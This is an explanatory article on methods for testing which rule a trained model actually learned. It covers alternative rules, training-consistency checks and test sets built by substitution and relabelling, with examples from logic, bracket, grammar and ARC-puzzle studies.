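# Testing which rule a model learned with substituted and relabelled test sets

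## Why a high test score leaves the learned rule open

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, which are inputs paired with correct answers called labels. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Developers keep some examples out of training to form the test set, and the model's accuracy is the share of these that it answers correctly after training.

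High test accuracy shows that a model did more than memorise. It doesn't show which rule the model learned, because two different rules can give the same answers on every example of the kind in the training and test sets. To find out which rule a model follows, researchers write down the second rule, work out its answers on inputs where the two rules disagree, and count how often the model gives those answers. The method has no settled name. Researchers have used it on logical formulas, strings of brackets and English grammar, often with small models trained for the purpose.

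McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, begin by observing that any finite training set fits several generalisations. Suppose someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". The word might mean "triangle" or "blue object", and the example fits both equally well. A learner that still settles on one meaning does so because of its own makeup, which machine-learning researchers call its inductive bias.

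### A truth table with a missing row

Suppose a model should learn "a or b", where a and b are statements, and its training data come from a source in which a and b are never true together. For example, a could be "the traffic light is red" and b could be "the traffic light is green". In logic, "or" has two readings. Inclusive "or" is true when at least one statement is true, and exclusive "or" is true when exactly one is.

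| a | b | Occurs in the training data | a inclusive-or b | a exclusive-or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | yes | false | false |
| true | false | yes | true | true |
| false | true | yes | true | true |
| true | true | no | true | false |

If the developers want inclusive "or", that is the **intended rule**, the one that supplies the ordinary test labels. Exclusive "or" is then an **alternative rule**, a different, explicitly stated rule that the model may have learned instead. Both are **training-consistent**, meaning they give the correct answer on every training example. The bottom row is a **distinguishing item**, a test item on which the intended and alternative rules give different answers. Substituting a single value in an existing item can produce one. For example, changing b from false to true in the second row gives the bottom row. In *Propositional Logic for Probing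 Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) examined an alternative rule that ignores "not". A formula such as "not (a or b)" is a distinguishing item for that rule, and they compared a model's output on it with the output on the same formula without the "not".

More data from the same source would not help, because even a million training examples would only repeat the top three rows. If the developers split off a test set at random, it also contains only those three rows, so a model that learned exclusive "or" scores 100%. The score can mislead even if the data include some items where both statements are true. If one item in a hundred were like this, the model would still score 99%.

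The same point can be put in algebra, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Inclusive "or" is a + b − ab and exclusive "or" is a + b − 2ab. They differ by ab, which is zero on every training row. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) generalises this by describing the unseen inputs with expressions that are zero on every training input. Adding any multiple of such an expression to the target function changes answers only on the unseen inputs, so the fit to the training data stays perfect. For rules that answer true or false, each missing row doubles the number that fit the training data, so one missing row leaves two and ten leave 1,024.

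Rows missing from a training set are harmless if they are missing at random. A truth table for 20 statements has more than a million rows, and a training set may skip most of them, but a random test set will include some of the skipped rows, and a model that only memorised will score worse on those. If the source lacks a whole kind of input, however, the test set will lack it too, and a high score won't show how the model handles it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes rules that fit only the training data, rules that also pass a test from the same source, and the intended rule, which must also work beyond that source.

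Gaps of this kind also occur in data that nobody designed to have them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) calls them systematic gaps and gives an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs labelled "implies", in either the training set or the test set. A model can therefore gain accuracy by treating "cat" as a sign that there is no implication, even though the word is irrelevant to whether one sentence implies the other.

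### What decides the answer on the missing row

Since several rules can fit the training data, something in the learner determines which one it learns. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a vote among three people, with +1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against. The target is the majority, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, and in the training data voters 1 and 2 never both vote against. The researchers prove that several simple kinds of network tend to learn the function that fits the training data and puts the least weight on products of many inputs. Their experiments suggest the same for some Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Here that function is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2, which matches the majority on all six vote patterns allowed in training. But when voters 1 and 2 vote against and voter 3 votes in favour, the majority is −1 and this function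 gives +1.

Networks may not always prefer the simpler rule on unseen inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a counter-example in which a Transformer was trained to compute the "and" of 20 bits. The last five bits were always 1 during training, so a rule that ignores them fits perfectly and is simpler in the sense just described. The trained Transformer still answered every item correctly when the researchers put a zero among those five bits. Abbe and colleagues themselves found that the preference can fade, depending for instance on whether each position in the network has access to later positions or only to earlier ones.

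English questions are a less artificial example. To turn a statement into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", which should become "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first auxiliary instead gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The two rules give the same result unless a clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main auxiliary, and McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained their models only on questions where the rules agree. In the median of 100 training runs, an LSTM with content-based attention produced the exact sentence for 100% of ordinary test items, but chose the correct first word for only 1% of the sentences where the rules differ.

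The architecture and the data do not determine the outcome either. For one type of simple recurrent network, accuracy on the separating sentences ranged from 17% to 90% between runs that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports a similar result for an already trained speech-recognition model adapted six times with different seeds. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the first set of recordings had the highest on the second.

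*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave this condition its usual name. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests measuring underspecification by counting the ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions on other inputs. For the toy "or", that count is two. Error rates like those from the speech experiment show that the runs differ, but not what each run does with the unfamiliar recordings. To find that out, someone has to propose a rule.

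### Two senses of "counterfactual"

Once an alternative rule is written down, every test item has both its ordinary label and a counterfactual label, which here means the label it would have if the alternative rule were correct. When both statements are true, the ordinary label is "true" and the counterfactual label is "false". The two labels are the same on the other three rows. The counterfactual label predicts how a model that follows exclusive "or" would answer, without implying that the answer is correct. The model is never given this label.

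Work on language data often uses the same word for edited training examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews with as few changes as possible, so that a negative review became positive or the reverse. They then added the rewritten reviews, with labels that were true of the new text, to the training data to correct what the model learned. An LSTM trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on rewritten ones; after training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. The equivalent for the truth table would be to add the missing row to the training set with the label "true", which would rule out exclusive "or".

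*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows, for a simple mathematical model, that adding edited training examples can give a worse result than adding no data if the edits change only some of the relevant features. Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets apply the same sort of edit to test items. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) treats counterfactual augmentation and contrast sets as one concept with different theoretical backgrounds. In both, the edited item has its true label.

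*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "counterfactual tasks" for prompts that state a change of rule. For example, a prompt might ask a language model to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the sum is 100 rather than 89. An answer that follows the stated rule counts as correct. When researchers test for a rule learned by accident, they don't tell the model about it, and an answer that matches that rule counts against the model.

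### What a named alternative adds to a low score

A model that learned the wrong rule will score badly on test items that distinguish that rule from the intended one, even with their ordinary labels. The low score shows that the model departed from the intended rule, but not what it did instead. If the model's answers agree with those of a named alternative rule, that rule is a possible explanation, so the extra labelling is still useful. A high score proves less than a low one, because, as Gardner and colleagues grant, contrast sets can expose a mismatch with the correct answers but cannot confirm a match, since nobody can label every input in the neighbourhood.

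In the toy "or" example, comparing the model's answers with a named rule is useful only when all four items are considered. Exclusive "or" predicts errors only on the both-true item, whereas a model that guesses would be wrong about half the time on every item. On the both-true item alone, the comparison adds nothing to the accuracy score. There are only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matches exclusive "or", and 20% accuracy always means 80% agreement with that rule.

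McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, made this kind of prediction about four models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models only checked whether all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. Under that rule, "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge", which is wrong. The models should therefore do almost perfectly on items where the word check gives the right answer and fail nearly completely where it does not. The results matched this prediction, with accuracy on the second group below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The word check was not strictly training-consistent, since 2,158 training examples supported it and 261 contradicted it, but being right in about 89% of the cases it covered was apparently enough for the models to learn it.

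When a model has more than two answers to choose from, it can have low accuracy without often giving the alternative rule's answer. Most of the question-forming models of McCoy, Frank and Linzen rarely produced the exact sentence that either rule would produce, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. Their full-sentence accuracy would have been low whichever rule they had learned. McCoy, Frank and Linzen therefore scored only the first word. For most models, more than 98% of first words were one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, so nearly every error was the alternative rule's answer. One network, however, began with the correct auxiliary in 43% of cases and with the auxiliary that came first in the original sentence in 45%. The remaining 12% or so matched neither rule, so the network's 57% error rate overstates its agreement with the alternative rule by that amount.

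A stated alternative can also be the wrong guess. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules: accept a string if it has as many closing as opening brackets, or accept it only if the brackets also nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data. On 1,000 strings that separate the rules, a model that counts gets 0% by the nesting rule and a model that nests gets 100%. Most of the models scored near one of these two values. A small third group scored in between. These models accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, although their scores look like the result of mixing counting and nesting. The researchers had not planned for that rule, and it is not training-consistent,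 since it gives the wrong answer on half of the strings that a model should reject. The models used it only on strings of a kind they had never seen.

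## Choosing alternative rules and checking that they fit the training data

An alternative rule is worth testing only if the model could have learned it from its training data. Checking this requires only the rule and the data, so researchers can do it before they train or test any model. They write the rule as a procedure, run it on every training example, and count the exceptions, the examples where its answer differs from the label. A rule with no exceptions is training-consistent, as exclusive "or" is on the toy data. The rule "answer with the value of a" has one exception there, the row where only b is true, so training would push a model away from it.

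A few exceptions don't eliminate a candidate rule, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed with their word check, but they limit how much it can explain. Suppose a rule is right on 90% of the examples from the training source and a model is right on 99%. They must disagree on at least 9% of the examples, so the rule can't fully describe what the model does. Researchers also need to count the distinguishing items in the test set to make sure it has some.

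Candidates come from theory, from a model's errors, or from an automated search.

### Candidates from theory, and cues that fit only approximately

McCoy, Frank and Linzen took both rules for forming questions from linguistics and knew them before they trained a model. In studies of this kind, researchers usually generate their own training data and leave out every example on which the rules differ, for instance by removing certain combinations of operators from a set of logical formulas. The exception count should then be zero for both rules, and checking this confirms that the filter worked.

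Theory can also suggest rules that fit only approximately. In an early example, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT, an early Transformer language model, on logic problems written in simple English (*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, 2023, first released in 2022). Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is happy", and if-then rules, and asks whether a further statement follows. Adding an if-then rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely the answer is "true". In one of their data sets, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. An alternative rule, "answer 'true' if there are more than 40 if-then rules", beats guessing but has many exceptions.

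Combining several such cues reduces the exceptions. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". The share rose to 97.5% among those whose rules also had a certain average length, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. A rule that combines enough cues can be nearly training-consistent, at least on some parts of the data, without any logical reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues found that BERT relied on cues. They generated problems with two methods. The first picked facts and rules at random and then computed the answer, while the second picked the answers and then chose facts and rules to match. The correct reasoning is the same for both. On problems that needed six reasoning steps, a model trained on problems from the first method scored 95.5% on new problems from that method and 57.3% on problems from the second. The researchers also set BERT's parameters by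 hand so that it solved every problem in the class, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure.

They then tested whether the model used the number of rules as a cue, by building a balanced data set in which about half the answers were "true" at every number of rules up to 80. The original model's score on six-step problems fell to 88.3% on this set, so it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on the second kind of problem, up from 57.3%, but it could well still have been using other cues.

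Balancing all the cues at once looked infeasible because the method works by discarding examples. To balance the problems with 15 facts, the researchers would have needed to generate 5.5 times as many examples as they kept. Balancing the average rule length as well raised the factor to 20, and adding the number of rules raised it to 55.6.

*Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) later added proof steps to the same problems, so that a model learns to choose the next inference and not just a final "true" or "false". In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) balance the data by adding examples instead of discarding them. For a provable problem, they delete facts or rules until the statement no longer follows, then add others to keep the problem about as complex as before. Including these near-copies, which have the opposite label, reduced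 the correlation between the number of rules and the label from 0.277 to 0.019, and the correlation between how often the queried statement appears and the label from 0.431 to 0.078.

This weakened several cues at once, which the earlier method could barely do. Vompa and Tammet trained small Transformers on the first kind of problem and tested them on the second. On problems no larger or deeper than those in training, the near-copies raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 percentage points on average if the models had also learned to write out proofs, but made no measurable difference otherwise. Learning to write out proofs added 18.9 points by itself.

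Vompa and Tammet also found a cue that earlier balancing had left in place. Zhang and colleagues had balanced their problems by reasoning depth, which they measured for unprovable statements by working backwards from the query. Measured forwards from the facts, most of the unprovable problems were shallow, so depth still partly predicted whether a statement was provable. Counting exceptions tests only the rules that someone thought to write down, and Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that models may still exploit more complex cues in their own data.

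### Candidates from errors and automated search

Researchers can also start from a model's wrong answer and ask which rule would have produced it. Such a rule can fail the consistency check and still describe the model's answers to unfamiliar inputs, as the unplanned first-symbol rule of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues did. The model must then behave differently on its training data.

Working backwards by hand is slow. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, automated it for the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The pairs serve as training data, although a language model reads them in its prompt and isn't trained on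 them.

The search starts from a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model receives this program, the puzzle and a person's wrong answer, and proposes edits to at most two, four or eight lines. The researchers run each edited program on the test grid and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, though on all but the smallest grids the output may differ by up to two cells. After filtering out likely slips, blank grids and plain copies, they applied this search to 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people and reproduced 49.1% of the attempts.

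The researchers then ran every remaining program on all the example pairs of its puzzle and sorted the programs by whether they got all, some or none of the pairs right. A program that gets every pair right but fails the test is a training-consistent alternative, and the researchers call such rules "arguably equally valid". If a program fits only some of the pairs, the solver saw examples that contradict it. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two pairs and fails on the third.

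Of the human errors that the search could reproduce, 1.7% matched programs that fit all the pairs, 20.9% matched programs that fit some, and 77.4% matched programs that fit none. The table compares people with two language models on the half of the puzzles that the models also attempted. Its last three columns break down only the reproduced errors.

| Solver | Accuracy | Errors reproduced | Fits all pairs | Fits some | Fits none |
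|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 1.8% | 22.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 7.3% | 33.6% | about 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 6.7% | 33.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 1.8% | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 1.1% | 14.7% | 84.2% |

Most rules inferred from errors fail the check, so anyone who picks alternatives this way can expect to reject most of them. For models that made fewer errors, a larger share of the inferred rules fit every example. One plausible reason is that a model with more room to reason tests its rule against the examples and drops it if it fails, so the remaining errors more often come from rules that fit all the examples.

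These shares are somewhat uncertain. About half the errors matched no program, and because the edits replace lines but never add any, rules more elaborate than the correct one are probably under-represented. A wrong answer also often matches more than one program, with a median of two per human error. To see how much this matters, LeGris and colleagues created 148 artificial errors from known programs. With up to three edits allowed, the search found some program for 99.3% of them, but found the original only about two-thirds of the time. Two programs that agree on the test grid may disagree on the example pairs, so one can pass the consistency check while the other fails.

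LeGris and colleagues also tried every possible single-line edit of the 400 hand-written solutions, which gave 16.7 million candidate programs. These reproduced 25.8% of the human errors on those puzzles, about half as many as the guided search did. The team used this exhaustive method only as a comparison for their own search, but it has an advantage for choosing alternative rules because it doesn't use anyone's answers. Researchers could keep every candidate that fits all the training pairs and gives a different output on the test grid, and so have a list of alternatives before testing any model.

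### Rules that models state themselves

Another way to get candidate rules is to ask the model. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC in which each puzzle is based on one concept, such as "inside and outside". Each model had to return an answer grid and state the rule behind it in words. The researchers took human rules and answers from an earlier study.

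The researchers checked by hand whether each rule fit the examples, because a rule written in English cannot be run as a program. They sorted the rules into three classes: correct and intended, correct on the examples but unintended, and incorrect. Four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average.

The models received the puzzles as tables of numbers, with each colour represented by a number from 0 to 9, and many of the unintended rules used those numbers. In one puzzle about "above" and "below", the solver should recolour cells according to where the odd colour lies. o3 gave a rule that starts from "the largest non-zero colour" and overwrites the cells above it. By coincidence, the odd colour had the higher number in both examples, so o3's rule fits them. Swapping the two colours' numbers would give a test item that distinguishes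 this rule from the intended one.

When the models answered the text version correctly with Python tools allowed, the rule they stated was correct but unintended in 20.9% of cases for o3, 19.7% for Gemini and 9.5% for Claude. For people, the figure was 3.9% of the rules that the researchers could classify. The paper's main figures, about 27% for o3 and 7% for people, are higher because they also include incorrect rules, which don't fit the examples. The comparison isn't quite even because people saw coloured pictures while the models got numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts.

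When o3's answer was wrong, 52.1% of its rules were correct but unintended. Across all 480 puzzles, o3 stated an alternative rule that fit the training data in roughly 137. In about 76 of those, its answer was still right because both rules gave the same output on the test grid. In another case, Claude took the colour with the lowest density to be the bottom shape in a stack. Its rule would have worked on every test grid supplied for that puzzle, so only a new grid could have distinguished it from the intended rule.

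A stated rule may not be the one the model used. The answer grids matched the stated rules in more than 90% of cases, but a match doesn't show which rule the model used if an alternative rule gives the same grid. The stated rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, the stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

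The intended rule also needs to be checked against the training examples. One ConceptARC puzzle had a misplaced cell in one of its examples, so even the intended rule did not fit every example. Leaving that puzzle out barely changed the results.

### Rules chosen after the errors are known

A rule's agreement with the errors it was derived from is not evidence for the rule. LeGris and colleagues kept a program only if it reproduced the wrong answer, so the match was guaranteed. Nearly all of the puzzles that came with hand-written solutions have only one test grid, so there is no second answer to check the program against.

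The more candidate rules are tested, the more likely one is to match the model by luck. Fifteen yes/no items allow 32,768 different patterns of answers, so a search through 40,000 rules that answer at random would on average find at least one that matches any given model on all fifteen. Checking that the rules fit the training data doesn't prevent this, because many rules can fit data with gaps. Fixing the rule's wording and then testing it on new distinguishing items helps, because a rule that had matched by luck would have about one chance in a million of matching the model on twenty new yes/no items.

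Beger and colleagues did part of this. After noticing the rules about colour numbers, they tested a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which leaves the puzzle the same but removes the order of the numbers. On ARC-AGI-1, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. It also fell on ARC-AGI-2.

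The researchers call this experiment preliminary. They take the drop in accuracy as a sign that models have overfitted to the digits and may be using number-based shortcuts. But the test didn't measure agreement with a named rule, and the model might just be worse at handling grids of punctuation marks. Shuffling the digits would be a better test because the symbols would stay familiar, and a rule such as "overwrite with the largest colour" would predict a specific wrong grid for each puzzle.

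### When the pretraining data are missing

Researchers can fully check whether a rule fits the training data only if they have all of the data. Vompa and Tammet did, because they trained their own small models on problems they had generated. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on logic problems after it had already learned from a large body of general text, so their counts cover only the logic training. Outsiders can't inspect the training data for o3, Gemini and Claude, so Beger and colleagues could check only the handful of examples in each prompt.

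A rule that fits those examples may have many exceptions in the pretraining data, and a rule that fails on them may have worked well during pretraining. For example, the colour numbers in the puzzles are arbitrary labels, but a language model has learned elsewhere that 8 is larger than 3, and it needs that knowledge to use a rule like "the largest colour". Beger and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 had trained on ARC puzzles written with the standard digits, which would explain the drop, but they can't check. When researchers can't inspect the pretraining data, they can say that a rule fits the examples in the prompt, or the data from a later stage of training, but they can't call it training-consistent for the model as a whole.

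## Building the variant test set by substitution and relabelling

Many alternative rules amount to misreading one token, such as taking "or" to mean exclusive "or". Researchers can work out the answers these rules give by editing each test item and running the program that produced the ordinary labels on the edited version, so they don't need to write a new program.

Let x be a test item, f the intended rule, and s the substitution that changes token t into t′. If a model reads t as t′ but otherwise follows the intended rule, its answer to x should be the correct answer to s(x). The alternative rule is therefore

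g(x) = f(s(x)).

For example, let x be "a or b", where a and b are both true, so f(x) is "true". Changing "or" to "exclusive or" gives s(x), whose correct answer is "false", so g(x) is "false". The edited items s(x) make up the variant test set. Relabelling replaces the ordinary label of x with the correct answer to s(x).

The rule g is training-consistent if f(s(x)) = f(x) on every training item. Exclusive "or" meets this condition on the toy data. The condition is easier to check when researchers use a held-out pattern, a combination of tokens that they remove from training and bring back at test time. Suppose they remove every formula in which "not" applies directly to "or". The rule "ignore 'not' everywhere" would still give the wrong label for many training items, but "ignore 'not' when it applies to 'or'" would give none, because its substitution doesn't change any training item. Researchers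 therefore have to specify which occurrences of a token the substitution s changes.

A substitution can also delete or move a token. Langedijk and colleagues removed "not" from their formulas, and in preliminary experiments they swapped it with the operator after it. Their formulas put each operator before its arguments, so the swap turns "not (a or b)" into "(not a) or b".

Some alternative rules can't be produced by substituting one symbol for another, so researchers would have to program them separately. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) gives language models the examples "33 − 27 = 60" and "11 − 9 = 20" and asks for 15 − 8. Reading "−" as "+" fits both examples and gives 23. Subtracting and then multiplying by ten also fits and gives 70, but no symbol substitution produces that rule. Of four older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered 23, while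 GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 70. An answer of 70 still leaves some doubt about the rule, because multiplying the absolute difference by ten also gives 70. Asking for 8 − 15 would separate these two rules, since the first gives −70 and the second gives 70.

### Regrading one output or comparing two

Researchers can score a substitution by regrading or by comparing. To regrade, they run the model on x only and check whether its output is a correct answer to s(x). To compare, they run the model on both x and s(x) and check whether the outputs match. The two methods give the same result if s(x) has only one correct answer and the model gives it, because both then check the output on x against that answer. They can disagree if the model gets s(x) wrong or if s(x) has several correct answers.

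Both can happen in Langedijk and colleagues' task, where the model must find values that make a formula true. If both variables must have a value, "a or b" has three correct answers and "not (a or b)" has one. The table shows how the two procedures would score some possible outputs when the alternative rule is to ignore "not".

| Output for "not (a or b)" | Output for "a or b" | Regrading | Comparing |
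|---|---|---|---|
| a true, b false | a true, b false | match | match |
| a true, b false | a false, b true | match | no match |
| a true, b false | both false | match | no match |
| both false | both false | no match | match |
| both false | a true, b false | no match | no match |

In the second row, both outputs are correct for "a or b". The model may well have ignored "not" and picked a different correct answer the second time, so comparing the outputs can miss a misreading. In the fourth row, the outputs match even though the model solved "not (a or b)" and failed on the easier formula. A model that always answers "both false" would produce a match on every item. Langedijk and colleagues avoid this error by first checking whether the output is valid for the original formula. If it is, they count it as correct, even if the model gives the same output for the edited formula.

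Regrading can also miss a misreading. Suppose a model reads "−" as "+" and sometimes forgets to carry, so it answers 75 to both "47 − 38" and "47 + 38". Regrading misses the misreading because 75 doesn't match the correct sum, 85, but comparing the model's two answers shows that they match.

One remedy is to keep only the items for which the model answers s(x) correctly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies a similar filter in a study that transfers part of a model's internal state from one input to another to test a hypothesis about its computation. It uses only pairs in which the model gets each input right on its own, so that a later failure is evidence against the hypothesis and not against the model's basic ability. A substitution test can't require a correct answer to x, because the alternative rule predicts errors there. Filtering on s(x) also tends to keep the easier items,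 so researchers should report how many they dropped.

Comparing the model's outputs on x and s(x) needs no labels, which helps if correct answers take a lot of computation. But the model must be able to handle s(x). If t′ is as unfamiliar in that context as t, the output on s(x) is weak evidence of how the model interprets t′.

### From selected items to a checked test set

Researchers have to select items that a model can't solve while ignoring the token. In a long random formula such as "(…) or (…)", a model can make one half true and ignore the other, along with any "not" inside it. Langedijk and colleagues therefore also built short test formulas from 17 templates and 13 subformulas. One template is "E or (e and not e)", where E stands for the subformula under test. The second half can never be true, so the model has to make E true.

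Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) make a similar selection in *ROBUSTLR*, an early benchmark. Its items, called theories, list facts and if-then rules, as in Zhang and colleagues' logic problems, but a statement can be true, false or unknown. Sanyal and colleagues edit only rules used in the statement's proof, because changing any other rule might not affect the answer.

Making the substitution in a formal version of the item is safer than making it in the text, because replacing a word in an English sentence can break the grammar or leave it unclear what "not" applies to. Sanyal and colleagues keep a symbolic version of every theory, edit that, and turn the result into English with fixed sentence templates.

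Next, a solver or a program computes the correct answers to the edited items. If an item has several correct answers, the program should check the model's output directly, because comparing it with one stored answer would undercount agreement. For example, the standard Transformer of Langedijk and colleagues gave a valid answer to 94.1% of ordinary test formulas but reproduced the solver's own answer for only 56.3%.

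Many tasks have no solver that can compute the new labels. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers tasks where the model must judge how two texts are related, such as whether one implies the other. It replaces one text with another drawn at random from the data and assigns a default label, on the assumption that the new pair is unrelated. People then check a sample by hand to see how often the assumption holds.

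Some edited items must then be removed. Removing the outer "not" from "not (a and not a)" leaves "a and not a", which no values can make true, so no output could agree with the alternative rule. Different items can also become identical after the edit, which would give one formula extra weight. Langedijk and colleagues removed unsatisfiable and duplicate formulas, and any with a double "not". Their training data contained no double "not", so including it would have added a second unfamiliar feature. This left 8,301 formulas.

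Finally, researchers mark the distinguishing items and count the labels among them. RobustLR shows why they need to do both. In one of its sets, the original theory consists of the rule "if p, then q" and the fact p, and the statement to judge is q. Sanyal and colleagues add a condition t to the rule with "and", and vary the facts and the conclusion. The table gives the correct answers for their six edits and the answers from two possible alternative rules. The last row is an item that isn't in the benchmark.

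| Rule | Facts | Correct answer | "And" read as "or" | Condition t ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if p and t, then q | p | unknown | true | true |
| if p and t, then q | p, t | true | true | true |
| if p and t, then q | p, not t | unknown | true | true |
| if p and t, then not q | p | unknown | false | false |
| if p and t, then not q | p, t | false | false | false |
| if p and t, then not q | p, not t | unknown | false | false |
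| if p and t, then q (extra item) | t | unknown | true | unknown |

Four of the six edits distinguish "and" from "or". None of them distinguishes a model that treats "and" as "or" from one that ignores the added condition, but the extra item would.

The labels are also badly unbalanced, because the correct answer to all four distinguishing edits is "unknown". RoBERTa-Large, a Transformer language model from 2019, scored 0.28 out of 1 on the "unknown" items in this set after training on theories with all the connectives, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the other two labels. The low score fits either of the alternative rules, but the same model scored only 0.14 on the "unknown" items in a parallel set where the added condition comes with "or". The facts in those items are "not p" and "not t", so the answer is "unknown" whether the model reads "or" correctly, reads it as "and" or ignores t. Misread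 connectives therefore can't fully explain the low scores on "unknown" items.

Removing the "unknown" label doesn't solve this. Sanyal and colleagues retrained and retested RoBERTa-Large without "unknown" items, and its average score on the edited sets rose from 0.47 to 0.83. But the only "and" edits left were the two with both p and t as facts, and a model that reads "and" as "or" also gets those right. It would be better to add items with other labels on which the two rules give different answers, if any exist. The balance of labels also affects how often a model agrees with the alternative rule by chance.

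### Controls for difficulty, damage and unfamiliar input

A model might agree with the alternative rule because the test items are difficult, rather than because it misreads the token. To check this, researchers train another model of the same design on the full data, including the held-out pattern, and test it on the same items. Langedijk and colleagues' full-data models solved at least 97.5% of the template formulas, so if a model trained without one pattern does much worse, the difficulty of the formulas doesn't explain the gap.

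Changing the training data might also have made the model worse in general, which would lower its accuracy even on items without the held-out pattern. Langedijk and colleagues found no such drop. They also compared individual outputs, since a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same. Full-data models that differed only in their seed gave different outputs for about 17% of formulas. Models trained without a pattern differed from a full-data model on at most 18% of the formulas that lacked it, so removing the pattern had hardly any effect on those formulas beyond the usual variation between runs.

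A third possibility is that any edit would change the output, because it makes the input unfamiliar. To test this, researchers make a substitution of the same size to a token that shouldn't affect the answer and see how often the output changes. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) reports such a test on written chains of reasoning that had led language models to the correct answer. Replacing one connective with a random one spoiled 22.8% of the chains, and replacing it with one from the same class, such as "but" with "however", spoiled 21.7%. Replacing a different kind of word with a random token spoiled 13.0%. Most of the damage from changing a connective therefore seems to come from disturbing the text at that position, whatever the new connective means, so the higher rate for connectives doesn't by itself show that the models depended on their logical meaning.

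Another check is to rewrite an item without changing its meaning. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote rules with standard logical equivalences, for example replacing "if p, then q" with "not p, or q". They tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. Depending on the model, 21.1% to 37.5% of answers changed, about 20 percentage points more than when they ran the same questions twice. Because answers can change even when the meaning doesn't, a changed answer after a substitution is weak evidence that a model took account of the token's meaning.

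Liu and colleagues argue that the rewritten versions weren't simply harder. Added difficulty should mostly turn right answers wrong, but between two rewritten versions of similar difficulty, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% went from wrong to right. This shows that answers can change without a change in difficulty. However, accuracy also fell by up to 20 points between the original and the rewritten questions, so difficulty probably explains some of the changes there.

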